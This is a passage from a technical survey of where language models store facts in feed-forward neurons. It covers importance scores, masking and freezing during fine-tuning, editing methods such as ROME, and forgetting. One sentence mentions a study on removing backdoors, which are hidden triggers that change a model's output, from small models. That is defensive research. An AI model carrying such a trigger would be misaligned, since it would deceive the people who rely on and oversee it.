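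Researchers disagree about what to do with the steady units. Wu and colleagues train them and freeze everything else. *Gradient-Free Continual Learning in Spiking Neural Networks via Inter-Spike Interval Regularization* (2026) protects them, on the grounds that a steady unit has settled into its task. That paper covers networks whose units send pulses, and it measures how much the time between pulses varies.

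### Three meanings of "neuron"

The table gives the three objects that go by this name in work on language models, with sizes for Llama 3.1 8B.

| "Neuron" | Number per layer | Weights in each | What freezing it holds fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit | 14,336 | 12,288 | How the unit responds to a given input, and the vector it then adds |
| Single weight $w_{ij}$ | 176 million | 1 | One entry of one matrix |
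| Row of $W_{\text{down}}$ | 4,096 | 14,336 | How the layer turns its activations into one coordinate of its output |

Dai and colleagues scored hidden units. A neuron is a single weight in the formulas of Li, Shi and colleagues, who freeze 80% of the neurons in each feed-forward layer they train. If those neurons are single weights scattered evenly through the matrices, each hidden unit in a model of this size would still have about 2,458 trainable weights. Practically no unit would be completely frozen, and a unit's key and value vectors could both change direction.

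Wang and colleagues score rows of $W_{\text{down}}$, which they call knowledge vectors. The name invites confusion with value vectors, which are the columns. A value vector holds one unit's contributions to all 4,096 coordinates of the residual stream, while a row holds all 14,336 units' contributions to one coordinate:

$$y_j = \sum_{i} v_{i,j}\,h_i$$

Freezing a row therefore protects one entry of every value vector but leaves the other entries trainable. If a unit's value vector is $(2, 1)$ and the first row is frozen, fine-tuning can still change the vector to $(2, -3)$, which may promote a different answer. With 70% of the rows frozen, 30% of the entries in every value vector remain trainable, even in units that store facts. One formula in *LoKI* multiplies a row by the activation of a single hidden unit, which would make more sense for a value vector, but the paper's definition and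 matrix sizes are both consistent with rows.

The meaning of "neuron" can vary even within a paper. Wu and colleagues define neurons as the columns of all three feed-forward matrices. In their notation, each column of the gate or up matrix belongs to one hidden unit, but each column of the down matrix contains the weights into one output coordinate, like the rows in *LoKI*.

To test their ranking, Wang and colleagues set 1% of the rows in Llama 3.1 8B to zero. Results on six benchmarks fell by an average of 36.73% when these were the rows that most often scored highest, and by 11.35% when they were the rows that most often scored lowest. The ranking separates more important rows from less important ones, although the test had no comparison with random rows. But even the lowest-scoring rows affect performance. That makes sense, since every row carries contributions from all the units in its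 layer.

### What the scoring data selects

The same formula picks out different units on different data. With prompts about one fact, it can pick out units that respond to that fact, as well as units for its general topic or its wording. Li, Shi and colleagues instead use Alpaca, a general set of instructions with responses. The loss covers whole responses, in which most tokens are ordinary words, so weights that handle grammar and phrasing are likely to score high.

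Wang and colleagues use MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. It covers far more knowledge, but the model answers with a letter, so rows that help the model pick an option and print "C" can also score highly. Scoring took 9.69 seconds per question on one consumer graphics card. At that speed, the benchmark's roughly 16,000 questions would take about 43 hours. With a reduced set, 97.57% of the selected rows were the same.

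Averaging importance scores over broad data dilutes the scores of weights that matter only for individual facts. A weight that scores 1 on one prompt in 10,000 and 0 on the others averages 0.0001. A weight that scores 0.001 on every prompt averages ten times as much, so it ranks higher.

Instead of averaging scores, Wang and colleagues mark the lowest-scoring rows in each layer for each question, then train the rows with the most marks. This has a similar effect, because a row that is essential to one question but marked on all the others would be among the first they overwrite.

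Wu and colleagues score units on the new task's training data, such as maths problems or medical questions. This is a reasonable way to choose which units to train, but it doesn't directly measure which units the old facts depend on.

An importance score may select different units even when the datasets test closely related abilities. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) searched 20 models for units involved in reasoning about other people's minds and about implied meaning. The selections held up when the researchers set aside a tenth of the test material, but different sets of material could lead to different groups of units. Scores may also become outdated once training starts. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) found that methods that locate the relevant parts once were less stable than a method that tries to anticipate where those parts will be.

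### General and specific units

Liu, Sun and colleagues, in *Edit Less, Achieve More*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, separate units that matter on all prompts from units that matter on a few. Their method, Neuron-Specific Masked Knowledge Editing, is for changing thousands of facts one after another. It scores a unit by amplifying its contribution and checking how much the log-probability of the target answer $y$ rises:

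$$\mathrm{Imp}(i) = \log p(y \mid x + \lambda h_i v_i) - \log p(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream vector and $\lambda$ is a factor such as 10 or 30. The method gets the probabilities by multiplying the vector directly by the output matrix, skipping all later layers. This saves computation but misses units that affect the answer through those layers. The omission could be serious, because the method edits layers 4 to 8 of a 32-layer model, and Geva and colleagues found that value vectors in lower layers seldom promote the next token directly.

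In a preliminary experiment on Llama 2 7B, the researchers looked for general units, which were active across biology and chemistry questions at high-school and college level, and specific units, which were active in only one subject or test. General units were the most common. Zeroing the ten highest-scoring general units cut accuracy on college biology from 37.5% to 4.17%, and zeroing 50 cut it to 0.69%. Zeroing ten and 50 units specific to that test lowered accuracy by only 2.04 and 6.25 percentage points, respectively. Specific units mattered more on high-school chemistry, where zeroing ten of them cut accuracy from 36.94% to 22.66%, while zeroing ten general units cut it to 1.48%.

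The general units seem to be necessary for any sensible output. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so a score below 5% means that the model has stopped giving usable answers, and Liu and colleagues report outputs such as brackets and corrupted symbols. This explanation fits the scores better than their conclusion that a small set of neurons holds much of the model's knowledge, and being necessary for sensible output is not evidence that the general units store biology.

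For editing, the method gives each unit two scores across $n$ prompts. One counts the prompts on which its importance is positive, and the other takes its highest importance on any prompt:

$$r_i^{\text{general}} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\mathrm{Imp}_j(i) > 0], \qquad r_i^{\text{specific}} = \max_j \mathrm{Imp}_j(i)$$

An average would hide the difference. A unit that scores 0.1 on each of ten prompts has the same average as one that scores 1.9 on a single prompt and −0.1 on the other nine. The first unit has a count of 10 and a maximum of 0.1, while the second has a count of 1 and a maximum of 1.9.

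The method can change any unit that ranks high enough on either score. It sets the cut-offs from the entropy of the importance scores. Entropy is high when importance is spread over many units, and the method then selects more of them. The resulting mask is not very sparse. In each edited layer of Llama 3 8B, it selects about 6,100 to 7,300 of the 14,336 units, or 42% to 51%.

Within this method, the exact score made little difference. After 2,000 edits, 93% or 94% had worked with each of three scores. The fastest score, which uses activations, took 22.3 seconds per edit, and the slowest took 30.4. Replacing the mask of zeros and ones with a mask that scaled each unit's update by its importance lowered edit success from 94% to 72%, and lowered the score for leaving unrelated answers alone from 0.74 to 0.19. Completely blocking updates to about half the units seems to have mattered more than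 ranking the units precisely.

### Tests with planted and deleted text

Chang and colleagues built two benchmarks to check whether scores find the right units. The first used 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and models trained on older text. For each sentence, they trained only a random 0.1% or 1% of a model's value vectors until the model had memorised the sentence, then tested whether each method could identify those vectors.

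The second benchmark used text that models had memorised in pretraining. The researchers collected 505 passages for each of two Pythia models, which are open models built for research, and 105 for GPT2-XL. Given the first 32 tokens of a Pythia passage, the model could reproduce the next 48 almost perfectly. The researchers zeroed the units that a method had selected for one passage, then measured how many tokens the model still got right in that passage and in the others.

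They tested activation size, integrated gradients and the exact effect of removing each unit by itself. They also adapted two pruning methods that learn a mask. Slimming multiplies each activation by an adjustable number $m_i$ and minimises

$$\ell(x) + \lambda \sum_i |m_i|$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on the passage. The second term pushes the mask towards zero, so only units that help to reproduce the passage keep a high value. Hard concrete is a variant that pushes each value close to either 0 or 1. Both need a separate training run for each passage.

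The results below are for the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. In the planting test, each method selected the same share of units as the researchers had trained. In the deletion test, each method selected 0.5% of the units in every layer except the first.

| Method | Found, 0.1% planted | Found, 1% planted | Accuracy lost on target passage (points) | Accuracy lost on other passages (points) |
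|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard concrete | 48.5% | 34.3% | 53.2 | 10.5 |
| Slimming | 48.3% | 37.0% | 45.1 | 7.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 18.0% | 11.6% | 30.3 | 2.1 |
| Removing units one by one | 16.5% | 10.6% | 25.9 | 2.5 |
| Activation size | 21.6% | 7.8% | 25.5 | 6.1 |
| Random | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.3 | 0.3 |

All the methods did far better than chance, but not well enough for a reliable mask. A mask of the right size from integrated gradients would have left more than four-fifths of the planted value vectors unprotected. Selecting five times as many units as the researchers had planted raised the share it found to 30.2% in the 0.1% test, while hard concrete reached 86.7%. However, integrated gradients was the most selective method, doing 14 times as much damage to the target passage as to the others, compared with 5 times for hard concrete.

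Removing units one by one did no better than integrated gradients. This is probably because it misses how units act together, whereas learned masks assess all the units at once. Some of the damage to other passages may also occur because the passages share units. In GPT2-XL, deleting one mailing address often damaged other addresses, and poems, Shakespeare and the Bible overlapped in a similar way.

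The planting test is somewhat artificial, because pretraining doesn't confine a sentence to a random set of value vectors, and some of the trained vectors may have contributed nothing. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) describes verbatim memory as spread over many triggers and entangled with general language ability, so a single fact might be easier to locate than a memorised passage. The benchmarks did not include activation times gradient, SNIP, Fisher information or the coefficient of variation, so they provide no direct evidence on the scores used by Li, Shi and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues.

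Later work has extended the deletion test. *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* uses a suite of small models to compare ways of removing memorised noise and backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's output). Most earlier methods were either fast or effective but not both, and a new method, BalancedSubnet, did best overall. *Finding DoRI* (2025) reports that very different activation patterns in image generators can produce the same memorised image. Units selected from one pattern can therefore miss others that also produce that image.

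*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) proposes a five-step check for claims that a behavior is located in a few neurons, including whether different datasets lead to the same neurons. It applied the check to neurons associated with false answers in two 4-billion-parameter models, using three question-answering datasets. The selected neurons helped predict false answers, and changing them affected the models' behavior, but they did not pass the stricter tests of whether the behavior is located only in them.

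## Whether high-scoring neurons hold the facts

To say that a unit holds a fact is to make up to four claims, and each needs its own test.

1. The unit is active when the model states the fact. Recording activations is enough to check this.
2. The unit affects the statement. Zeroing or amplifying it should change the answer's probability.
3. The model cannot state the fact without the unit. Suppressing it should make the model lose the answer, however one words the question.
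4. The unit holds this fact and no other. Suppressing it should leave other facts intact.

Dai and colleagues' experiments on BERT support the claims that high-scoring neurons are active when the model recalls a fact and that they influence its answer. The evidence that models need these neurons to recall the fact is mixed, because suppressing them made Mistral and Llama models lose fewer correct answers when the prompt included worked examples. The claim that the neurons are exclusive to one fact has the least support, since facts with the same relation often shared neurons even in BERT.

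### Units for grammar

The score works equally well for things that are not facts, which is odd if it picks out the places where a model keeps facts. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied Dai and colleagues' procedure, with the same thresholds, to grammatical number in BERT. Their sentences tested determiner-noun agreement, as in "those horses" rather than "that horses". They searched for neurons separately for each of 283 determiner-noun pairs, placing each pair in 1,000 different sentences.

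Unit 2096 in layer 10 appeared in 93% of the pairs with "this" and 75% of those with "that". Unit 1094 in layer 9 appeared in every pair with "these" or "those". Neither appeared in pairs of the opposite grammatical number. Like the units for facts, these were in the top layers, and measures of score concentration fell in the same range for grammar and facts.

Zeroing the plural unit lowered the probability of plural words that had not been used in the search, such as "both" and "several". It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can precede a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but more often precedes a plural one. The unit therefore seems to track which words often occur together, and to follow the grammatical rule only approximately.

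Editing the units changed the average probabilities of the four determiners by factors of about 2 to 4, but BERT seldom switched to the wrong form. Accuracy fell from 100% to 94.8% on the main set of sentences and by 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points on three others. The drops can be this small because the right form is usually much more probable than the wrong one before the edit. If the right form has a probability of 0.10 and the wrong form 0.001, halving the first and tripling the second still leaves 0.05 against 0.003.

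Niu and colleagues also tested ROME, an editing method that Meng and colleagues published in 2022. It changes $W_{\text{down}}$ in one feed-forward layer so that a prompt about a chosen subject produces a new answer. The edits worked on the original prompts at least 96% of the time in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, but they often failed on related statements. After an edit that changed its answer for Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL still described Rome as the capital of Italy. For relations that should hold in both directions, the reverse statement changed in 24% to 34% of cases. When the test replaced a field of work with the matching occupation, such as "linguistics" with "linguist", the edits worked in 52% to 58% of cases. Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

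That conclusion is stronger than the experiments support. A memory can hold grammar as well as facts, so finding both in the same layers does not show that the layers store neither. The reversal test assumes that a model has one entry per fact, but it might have separate entries for "Canada's capital" and "the country whose capital is Ottawa", in which case editing one would not change the other. The distinction between knowledge and word patterns also matters little to an engineer who only wants the model to keep answering "Ottawa".

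The small number of overturned answers is more of a problem for freezing, because it suggests that most of the support for an answer lies outside the selected units. However, that result comes from editing one or two units in an old model. The later experiments on Mistral and Llama suppressed more units and changed most answers.

### Units for people and places

The best recent evidence for localisation concerns subjects, not individual facts. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for "entity cells", single hidden units that respond to one person, place or organisation. For each of 200 well-known subjects, they wrote prompts about different attributes, such as the subject's origin and role. They standardised each unit's activation against its mean and standard deviation on generic text, then ranked units by

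$$S = \frac{\bar z^{\,2}}{s_z}$$

Here $\bar z$ and $s_z$ are the mean and standard deviation of the unit's standardised activation over the prompts about one subject. A unit scores highly if it activates strongly whenever the subject is mentioned, whatever the prompt asks.

In Qwen 2.5 7B, 99% of the top-ranked units were in the first six of 28 layers. Yona and colleagues then multiplied each unit's activation by a negative number. Multiplying the Barack Obama unit's activation by −3 cut a normalised measure of recall about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 units, 131 passed this kind of test. The same unit usually ranked first when the prompts misspelled Obama's name, and the units for other subjects were similarly robust to acronyms and translation.

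They also tried activating a unit without naming its subject. They replaced the subject's name in a question with "X", gave X the average vector for all the subjects, and switched on one unit for the original subject. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, the first token of a correct answer was among the model's five most likely tokens 63.3% of the time. The rate was 1.8% both with the average vector alone and with another subject's unit switched on. Using several units instead of one barely helped.

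This is much better evidence of specificity than the BERT experiments provide, and it shows that one unit can be enough to bring up facts about a subject. It is weaker evidence of necessity, because multiplying an activation by −3 reverses the unit's effect, which can do more damage than removing it. The injection strength was also chosen separately for each subject, which may exaggerate the result. The effects were weaker and less consistent in the other six models, including Llama 3.1 8B.

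Even in the successful cases, the unit supplies the subject's identity, not the facts about it. Switching on Obama's unit helps the model answer a question about his spouse, but other weights must connect Obama to Michelle. Freezing only the unit would still let those weights change.

### Locating a fact and editing it

Researchers often treat a successful edit as proof that they have found where a fact is stored. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this assumption with causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues used to choose which layers to edit. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject's token vectors so that the model no longer predicts the answer, then copies internal vectors from a normal run into the noisy one. The more this restores the answer's probability, the more information about the fact those vectors carry.

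Hase and colleagues measured the restored share as

$$\frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{normal}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

In one example, the probability of "Seattle" after a prompt about the Space Needle was 0.923 normally and 0.001 with noise. Restoring the probability to 0.462 would count as a tracing effect of 0.5.

Hase et al. (2023) used causal tracing to locate 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter open model with 28 layers, and used the editing method ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers. If editing worked best where a fact was stored, edits would be more successful at layers with a stronger tracing effect. The correlation between the two was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

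Those two percentages overstate how decisive the result is. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so once the layer was known, there was little variation left for tracing to explain. But the finding also held when the researchers tried harder versions of the task, such as erasing or strengthening facts, using ROME, a related method called MEMIT, and restricted fine-tuning. In these experiments, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

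Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model adds in another. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Their experiments compared whole layers, so they do not test whether integrated gradients finds the right units within a layer. They do make Dai and colleagues' successful edits weaker evidence that the edited neurons store the facts. Causal tracing placed many facts in layers 16 to 20, but ROME could change answers by editing much earlier layers. If ordinary fine-tuning can do the same, freezing the units that store a fact would not be enough to protect it.

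### Several sets of units for one fact

A unit can contribute to a fact without being necessary for it, because other units may do the same job. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, call such units degenerate knowledge neurons, after a term in biology for different structures that can perform the same function. For example, suppose a search finds ten units for a fact. Suppressing only units 1 and 2, or only units 3, 4 and 5, has little effect, but suppressing all five makes the answer's probability drop sharply.

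In general, let $N$ be all the units located for a fact and $P(N)$ the answer's probability when they are all working. A group $D$ is degenerate if

$$P(N) - P(N \setminus S) \le T_{\text{low}} \quad \text{for every proper subset } S \subsetneq D$$

$$P(N) - P(N \setminus D) > T_{\text{high}}$$

where $N \setminus S$ means that the units in $S$ are suppressed, and the two thresholds define a small and a large drop. Ten units have 1,023 non-empty subsets, and the number doubles with each extra unit. Chen and colleagues therefore searched only for pairs, starting with units whose individual removal made little difference. They found such pairs in BERT, GPT-2 and multilingual versions of both. They stress that these units are not spare copies that one could safely delete, because each may also serve other facts.

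Two units could meet the definition of degenerate even if neither contains a copy of the fact. Suppose that the right answer has only one rival and leads it by 6 in log-odds, and that two units contribute 3 each by amplifying a signal from elsewhere. The answer's probability is 0.998 with both units, 0.95 with one and 0.5 with neither. The pair could count as degenerate because probabilities level off near 1, so removing one unit lowers the probability only slightly.

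The search can also miss real substitutes because it covers only units that already scored highly. Integrated gradients multiplies the gradient term by a unit's activation, so a backup unit that has zero activation in normal runs scores zero, even if it would take over when the others failed.

There is also redundancy between layers. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest sequences of layers that could process a subject's vector and still lead to the right answer. To show that a layer was unnecessary, they skipped it and gave it activations from a different subject, such as Bill Gates when the question was about Angela Merkel's mother tongue. They tested 2,000 prompts on each of two models.

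| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average layers in the main sequence, including the embedding layer | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Prompts with a different sequence that also worked | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average layers in the alternative sequence | 9.47 | 10.47 |

The alternative sequences usually finished much deeper in the model. In about a third of prompts, the early layers of one sequence also worked when joined to later layers of the other. The search was not exhaustive, so there may be more alternatives. However, Hochman and colleagues note that the model may not use these alternatives in normal runs. Each layer in the experiment included both attention and the feed-forward part, so the results do not show which of the two supplied the fact.

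One proposed explanation for Hase and colleagues' finding is that if an answer needs several processing steps, an edit can succeed by changing any necessary one, whether or not the fact is stored there.

### Different wordings, different units

Dai and colleagues kept only the units that several phrasings of a fact shared. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, measured this overlap before filtering in GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. For each fact, they divided the number of units found for at least two phrasings by the number found for at least one. They classed facts with a low ratio as inconsistent.

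Under one threshold, three scoring methods all classed 77% of facts in Llama 3 8B as inconsistent, compared with 55% in Llama 2 and 42% in GPT-2. These shares depend on the threshold, so the ratios are more informative. In Llama 3, the ratio averaged 0.03 for inconsistent facts and only 0.16 to 0.19 for consistent ones. Most of the units found for a fact therefore appeared for just one of its phrasings.

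Errors in the scores could produce much of this. In Chang and colleagues' planting test, integrated gradients found only 18% of the right units when it selected as many units as there were right ones. Suppose a fact has a fixed set of units, each of nine searches finds a random 18% of them, and the wrong selections differ every time. The ratio would then be about 0.06, even though the fact's location never changed. Using three methods does not rule this out, because all three are versions of integrated gradients.

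The results of an erasure experiment are harder to explain as error. The researchers set the weights of the units found for one phrasing to zero, then tested that phrasing and others. For inconsistent facts in Llama 3, the success score was 0.34 on the original phrasing and 0.04 on the others, so the selected units mattered mainly for the wording used to find them. For consistent facts, the scores were similar, at 0.28 and 0.30.

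Erasing every unit found for any phrasing raised the score on other phrasings from 0.04 to 0.40, but it also doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text. A better rule was to score each unit by

$$\beta_1\,\mu_i - \beta_2\,\sigma_i$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of its score across phrasings, and the two $\beta$ values set their relative weight. This favours units that matter for all the phrasings. It achieved 0.30 on other phrasings and raised perplexity by only 9%. So there are some units that a fact uses across wordings, even when most of the units in a single search are specific to one.

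Chen and colleagues argue that attention determines which of the knowledge neurons become active. When they weakened the positions with the highest attention scores, the knowledge neurons for the current wording became less active, while those for other wordings and a random selection of neurons changed much less. A fact's feed-forward neurons could therefore keep their weights during fine-tuning but stop firing because attention had changed.

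### Units that serve several facts

A unit that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an idealised feed-forward layer in which one unit detects the Golden Gate Bridge and one weight connects it to "in San Francisco". It adds that the features a model uses rarely correspond to single units in practice. A network can instead represent each feature as a pattern of activity across several units, which lets it represent more features than it has units.

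A small example shows how facts could share units without interfering with one another. Let $D$, $P$ and $R$ be output directions that promote "Dublin", "Paris" and "Rome", and give three hidden units the value vectors

$$v_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(D+P-R), \quad v_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(D+R-P), \quad v_3 = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+R-D)$$

Suppose that a question about Ireland's capital activates units 1 and 2, one about France's activates units 1 and 3, and one about Italy's activates units 2 and 3. The outputs are then

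$$v_1+v_2 = D, \qquad v_1+v_3 = P, \qquad v_2+v_3 = R$$

The layer gives all three answers correctly, although no unit corresponds to a single answer. Unit 1 promotes Dublin and Paris equally. Zeroing it leaves only $v_2$ contributing to the answer about Ireland, so Dublin ties with Rome. A suppression test would correctly show that unit 1 matters for Ireland, but it matters just as much for France.

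Balogh's replication in GPT-2 Small found an extreme case of sharing, in which eight last-layer units each ranked among the 20 highest-scoring for at least 16 of the 20 factual prompts, despite answers as different as "Jupiter" and "Au". Balogh argues that such units adjust or route an answer that attention has already supplied, which would explain why zeroing them raised the right answer's probability. Balogh accepts that feed-forward layers in the middle of a model may do more to promote the right answer.

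Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, compared units with individual weights directly. They trained masks to remove small groups of related facts from GPT-2 models. Most were simple category statements, such as that a house is a building. The training objective had four parts:

$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{suppress}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{other facts}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{text}} + \lambda_4 L_{\text{size}}$$

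The first term pushes the model towards random guesses on the target facts. The next two terms keep its predictions on other facts and ordinary text close to the originals, and the last keeps the removed part small. The masks covered the attention and feed-forward weights in the upper half of the model. The table gives the average increase in perplexity for GPT-2 Small, with the original values in the top row.

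| Removed | Share removed | Target facts | Other facts | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original perplexity) | 0% | 162.4 | 73.2 | 37.7 |
| Chosen weights | 1.4% | +590.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Random weights | 1.4% | +24.3 | +14.6 | +2.2 |
| Chosen neurons | 4.7% | +715.9 | +22.2 | +4.1 |
| Random neurons | 4.7% | +23.8 | +8.3 | +8.3 |

Removing only the chosen weights affected the target facts far more than other facts. Removing whole neurons, meaning all the weights connected to each one, also suppressed the target facts but damaged other facts more than removing random neurons did. One would expect this if facts share neurons but depend on different combinations of weights. The results come from small models and simple facts, so they may not fully apply to current models.

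The search did not find a unique set of weights either. When Bayazit and colleagues repeated it with different random starting points, two masks for the same facts shared only 3% to 4% of their combined weights, about five times the overlap of random masks this size. Removing only the weights that three masks shared had almost no effect on the target facts.

Each of these masks could suppress the facts by itself, and they may interrupt the same computation at different places. Their low overlap therefore does not show that the model has several complete copies of a fact. Degenerate neurons are a different kind of evidence, because a fact is lost only when they are suppressed together.

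Weights outside the feed-forward layers also seem to be involved. The learned weight masks were densest in attention layers, often in particular attention heads, the separate units within those layers. But *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) reports that disabling feed-forward layers reduces information about a subject more than disabling attention does. Both findings can be true, because one part may supply most of the information while the other may still be needed to use it. Niu and colleagues used causal tracing and found that the relative contributions of feed-forward layers and attention varied from fact to fact.

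### What a mask would protect

Suppressing chosen units while leaving the rest of the model unchanged can show that a fact needs those units. That evidence is not enough to justify freezing them, because freezing keeps them fixed while the other weights change. The units must also be able to preserve the fact through those changes.

If a few neurons contain the fact, freezing only those neurons could protect it and leave almost the whole model free to learn. Freezing most of the layer would add little protection and remove much of the layer's capacity to learn. If the neurons are entity cells, which identify the subject, freezing only them would help the model keep recognising the subject, but the links to particular facts could still change. Freezing most of an early layer would preserve recognition of many subjects, but their links to facts could also still change.

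A fact is harder to protect if recalling it takes a chain of processing steps. Freezing a few neurons might cover one step, and freezing most of a layer would cover many steps, but only in that layer. Hochman and colleagues' results suggest that a typical fact in Llama needs several layers, and attention could still change in all of them.

Freezing is more promising if several sets of units support a fact in parallel, since keeping one set intact might be enough. But fine-tuning can also make the unfrozen units raise the score of a different answer. If the frozen set adds 3 to the score of "Dublin" and fine-tuning makes another set add 5 to the score of "Cork", the model will answer "Cork". Freezing most of the layer leaves fewer units that fine-tuning could change in this way.

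When a fact is a pattern over many shared units, freezing a few units protects only part of it. If a fact uses 20 units in a layer, freezing a random 90% of the layer would preserve most of the pattern, leaving two of the 20 units trainable on average, but it would also make the frozen units unavailable for other updates. In the three-capital example, freezing units 1 and 2 to protect Dublin leaves only unit 3 for correcting the answer about France, and any change to unit 3 also affects Italy.

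These views predict different results for a random-mask control, which freezes the same number of units in the same layers but chooses them at random. If a few units contain the facts, a small mask based on scores should protect the facts far better than a small random one. If the facts are spread widely, the two masks should protect them about equally well. Large masks are much less informative, because a random mask that covers 90% of a layer will include about 90% of the important units.

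## What is lost when a fine-tuned model forgets

A wrong answer after fine-tuning doesn't establish that training overwrote a fact's neurons, because changes elsewhere in the model can produce the same mistake.

### Three ways to lose an answer

Suppose a model completed "The capital of Ireland is" with "Dublin" before fine-tuning but not after. There are three main possibilities.

1. Fine-tuning damaged the stored association. The weights that linked Ireland to Dublin have changed, so the model can't produce the answer however one asks.
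2. The association is intact, but the prompt no longer calls it up. After fine-tuning on questions about companies, for example, the model might answer any short question with a company name, yet still mention Dublin in a travel guide to Ireland.
3. The output step no longer favours the right token. The model retrieves the answer as before, but "Dublin" now scores lower than another word.

The last case is easy to see in numbers. The score of token $t$ is

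$$z_t = h \cdot w_t$$

where $h$ is the final residual stream vector and $w_t$ is the token's row in the output matrix. If $h = (2, 1)$, "Dublin" has the row $(2, 0)$ and "Cork" has the row $(1, 1)$, the scores are 4 and 3. If training moves Dublin's row to $(1.2, 0)$, its score drops to 2.4 and the model answers "Cork", although $h$ hasn't changed.

Freezing feed-forward units with a mask protects most directly against damage to the stored association. It may also help preserve access to the fact if the frozen units help select it, but the output matrix can still change. In principle, four tests can distinguish these cases.

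| Test | Damaged association | Lost access | Changed output step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the prompt | Answer stays lost | Some wordings bring it back | Answer stays lost if it needs the same token |
| Probe the internal vectors | No layer carries the answer | Layers carry it for some prompts | Late layers carry it |
| Retrain briefly on data without the fact | Little recovery | Fast recovery | Recovery if the data contain the missing tokens |
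| Restore some old weights | Recovery from restoring the link | Recovery from restoring what selects the fact | Recovery from restoring the output matrix |

Rephrasing a prompt is a better test of whether a fine-tuned model still has an ability if the new wording adds no information. *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024) tests both adding irrelevant text to the prompt and supplying a correct line of reasoning. Recovery with irrelevant text is stronger evidence that the model kept the ability, because a line of reasoning can give away part of the answer.

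*BERTnesia* (2021) counts a fact as forgotten only if a probe question could retrieve it from some layer of the original BERT but cannot retrieve it from any layer of the fine-tuned model. Even then, a different question might still retrieve it.

In *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025), researchers trained a model to forget a set of news articles, then retrained it on general instructions that were unlikely to overlap with the articles. The model's knowledge of the news came back. Ordinary fine-tuning may do more lasting damage than this deliberate unlearning did, but the case shows that a model's failure to answer doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

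Restoring old weights can help locate the harmful changes, but it can't prove that the fine-tuned model still held the fact, because the old weights may bring the missing information back. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025), returning 20% of the parameters to their pretrained values improved every version of Llama 3 8B that had been fine-tuned on 1,920 examples, in one case by 9.85%. Some of the updates were therefore harmful, but any of the three kinds of loss could explain the result.

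### Facts that come back

Invented biographies provide the clearest evidence of lost access to knowledge, because researchers can be sure that facts about one person reveal nothing about another. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model on statements about 100,000 invented people, then taught it to answer questions about them. When they trained it on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

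They then took the model at various points in this training, retrained it on questions about half of the old people, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy was nearly 100% for the model taken after 150 steps and 96% for the one taken at the end. Retraining could not have taught the model the answers for the test group, so the answers must still have been in its weights.

The experiment used a very low learning rate on a model that had already learned its facts thoroughly, so other models may lose more. But the gap is large enough to show that accuracy alone can greatly overstate the loss of stored facts.

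Zheng and colleagues attribute the drop to a loss of "task alignment", the ability to apply existing knowledge to a task. They trace much of this loss to the input embeddings and bottom layers. Freezing these raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, while the model still learned over 99% of the new answers. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights with high Fisher information, reached only 13% at a similar level of new learning. Importance scores can therefore miss the weights that would be most useful to protect. Mixing in 20% of the old data raised accuracy on the old questions much further, to 77%.

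Other kinds of training provide similar evidence. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Kotha and colleagues (ICLR 2024), who proposed that fine-tuning makes a model too likely to treat a prompt as a task from the new data. Making prompts look less like the new data restored lost abilities.

In their own experiment, O'Neill and colleagues taught Qwen 3 4B twenty invented facts, such as that "Zorvathine" is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, they trained a small LoRA update and merged it into the weights before starting the next. They then tested the model on the first 19 facts with new questions. Some questions required the model to apply a fact or combine it with other knowledge, for example to work out that a Zorvathine container would melt if it held liquid nitrogen.

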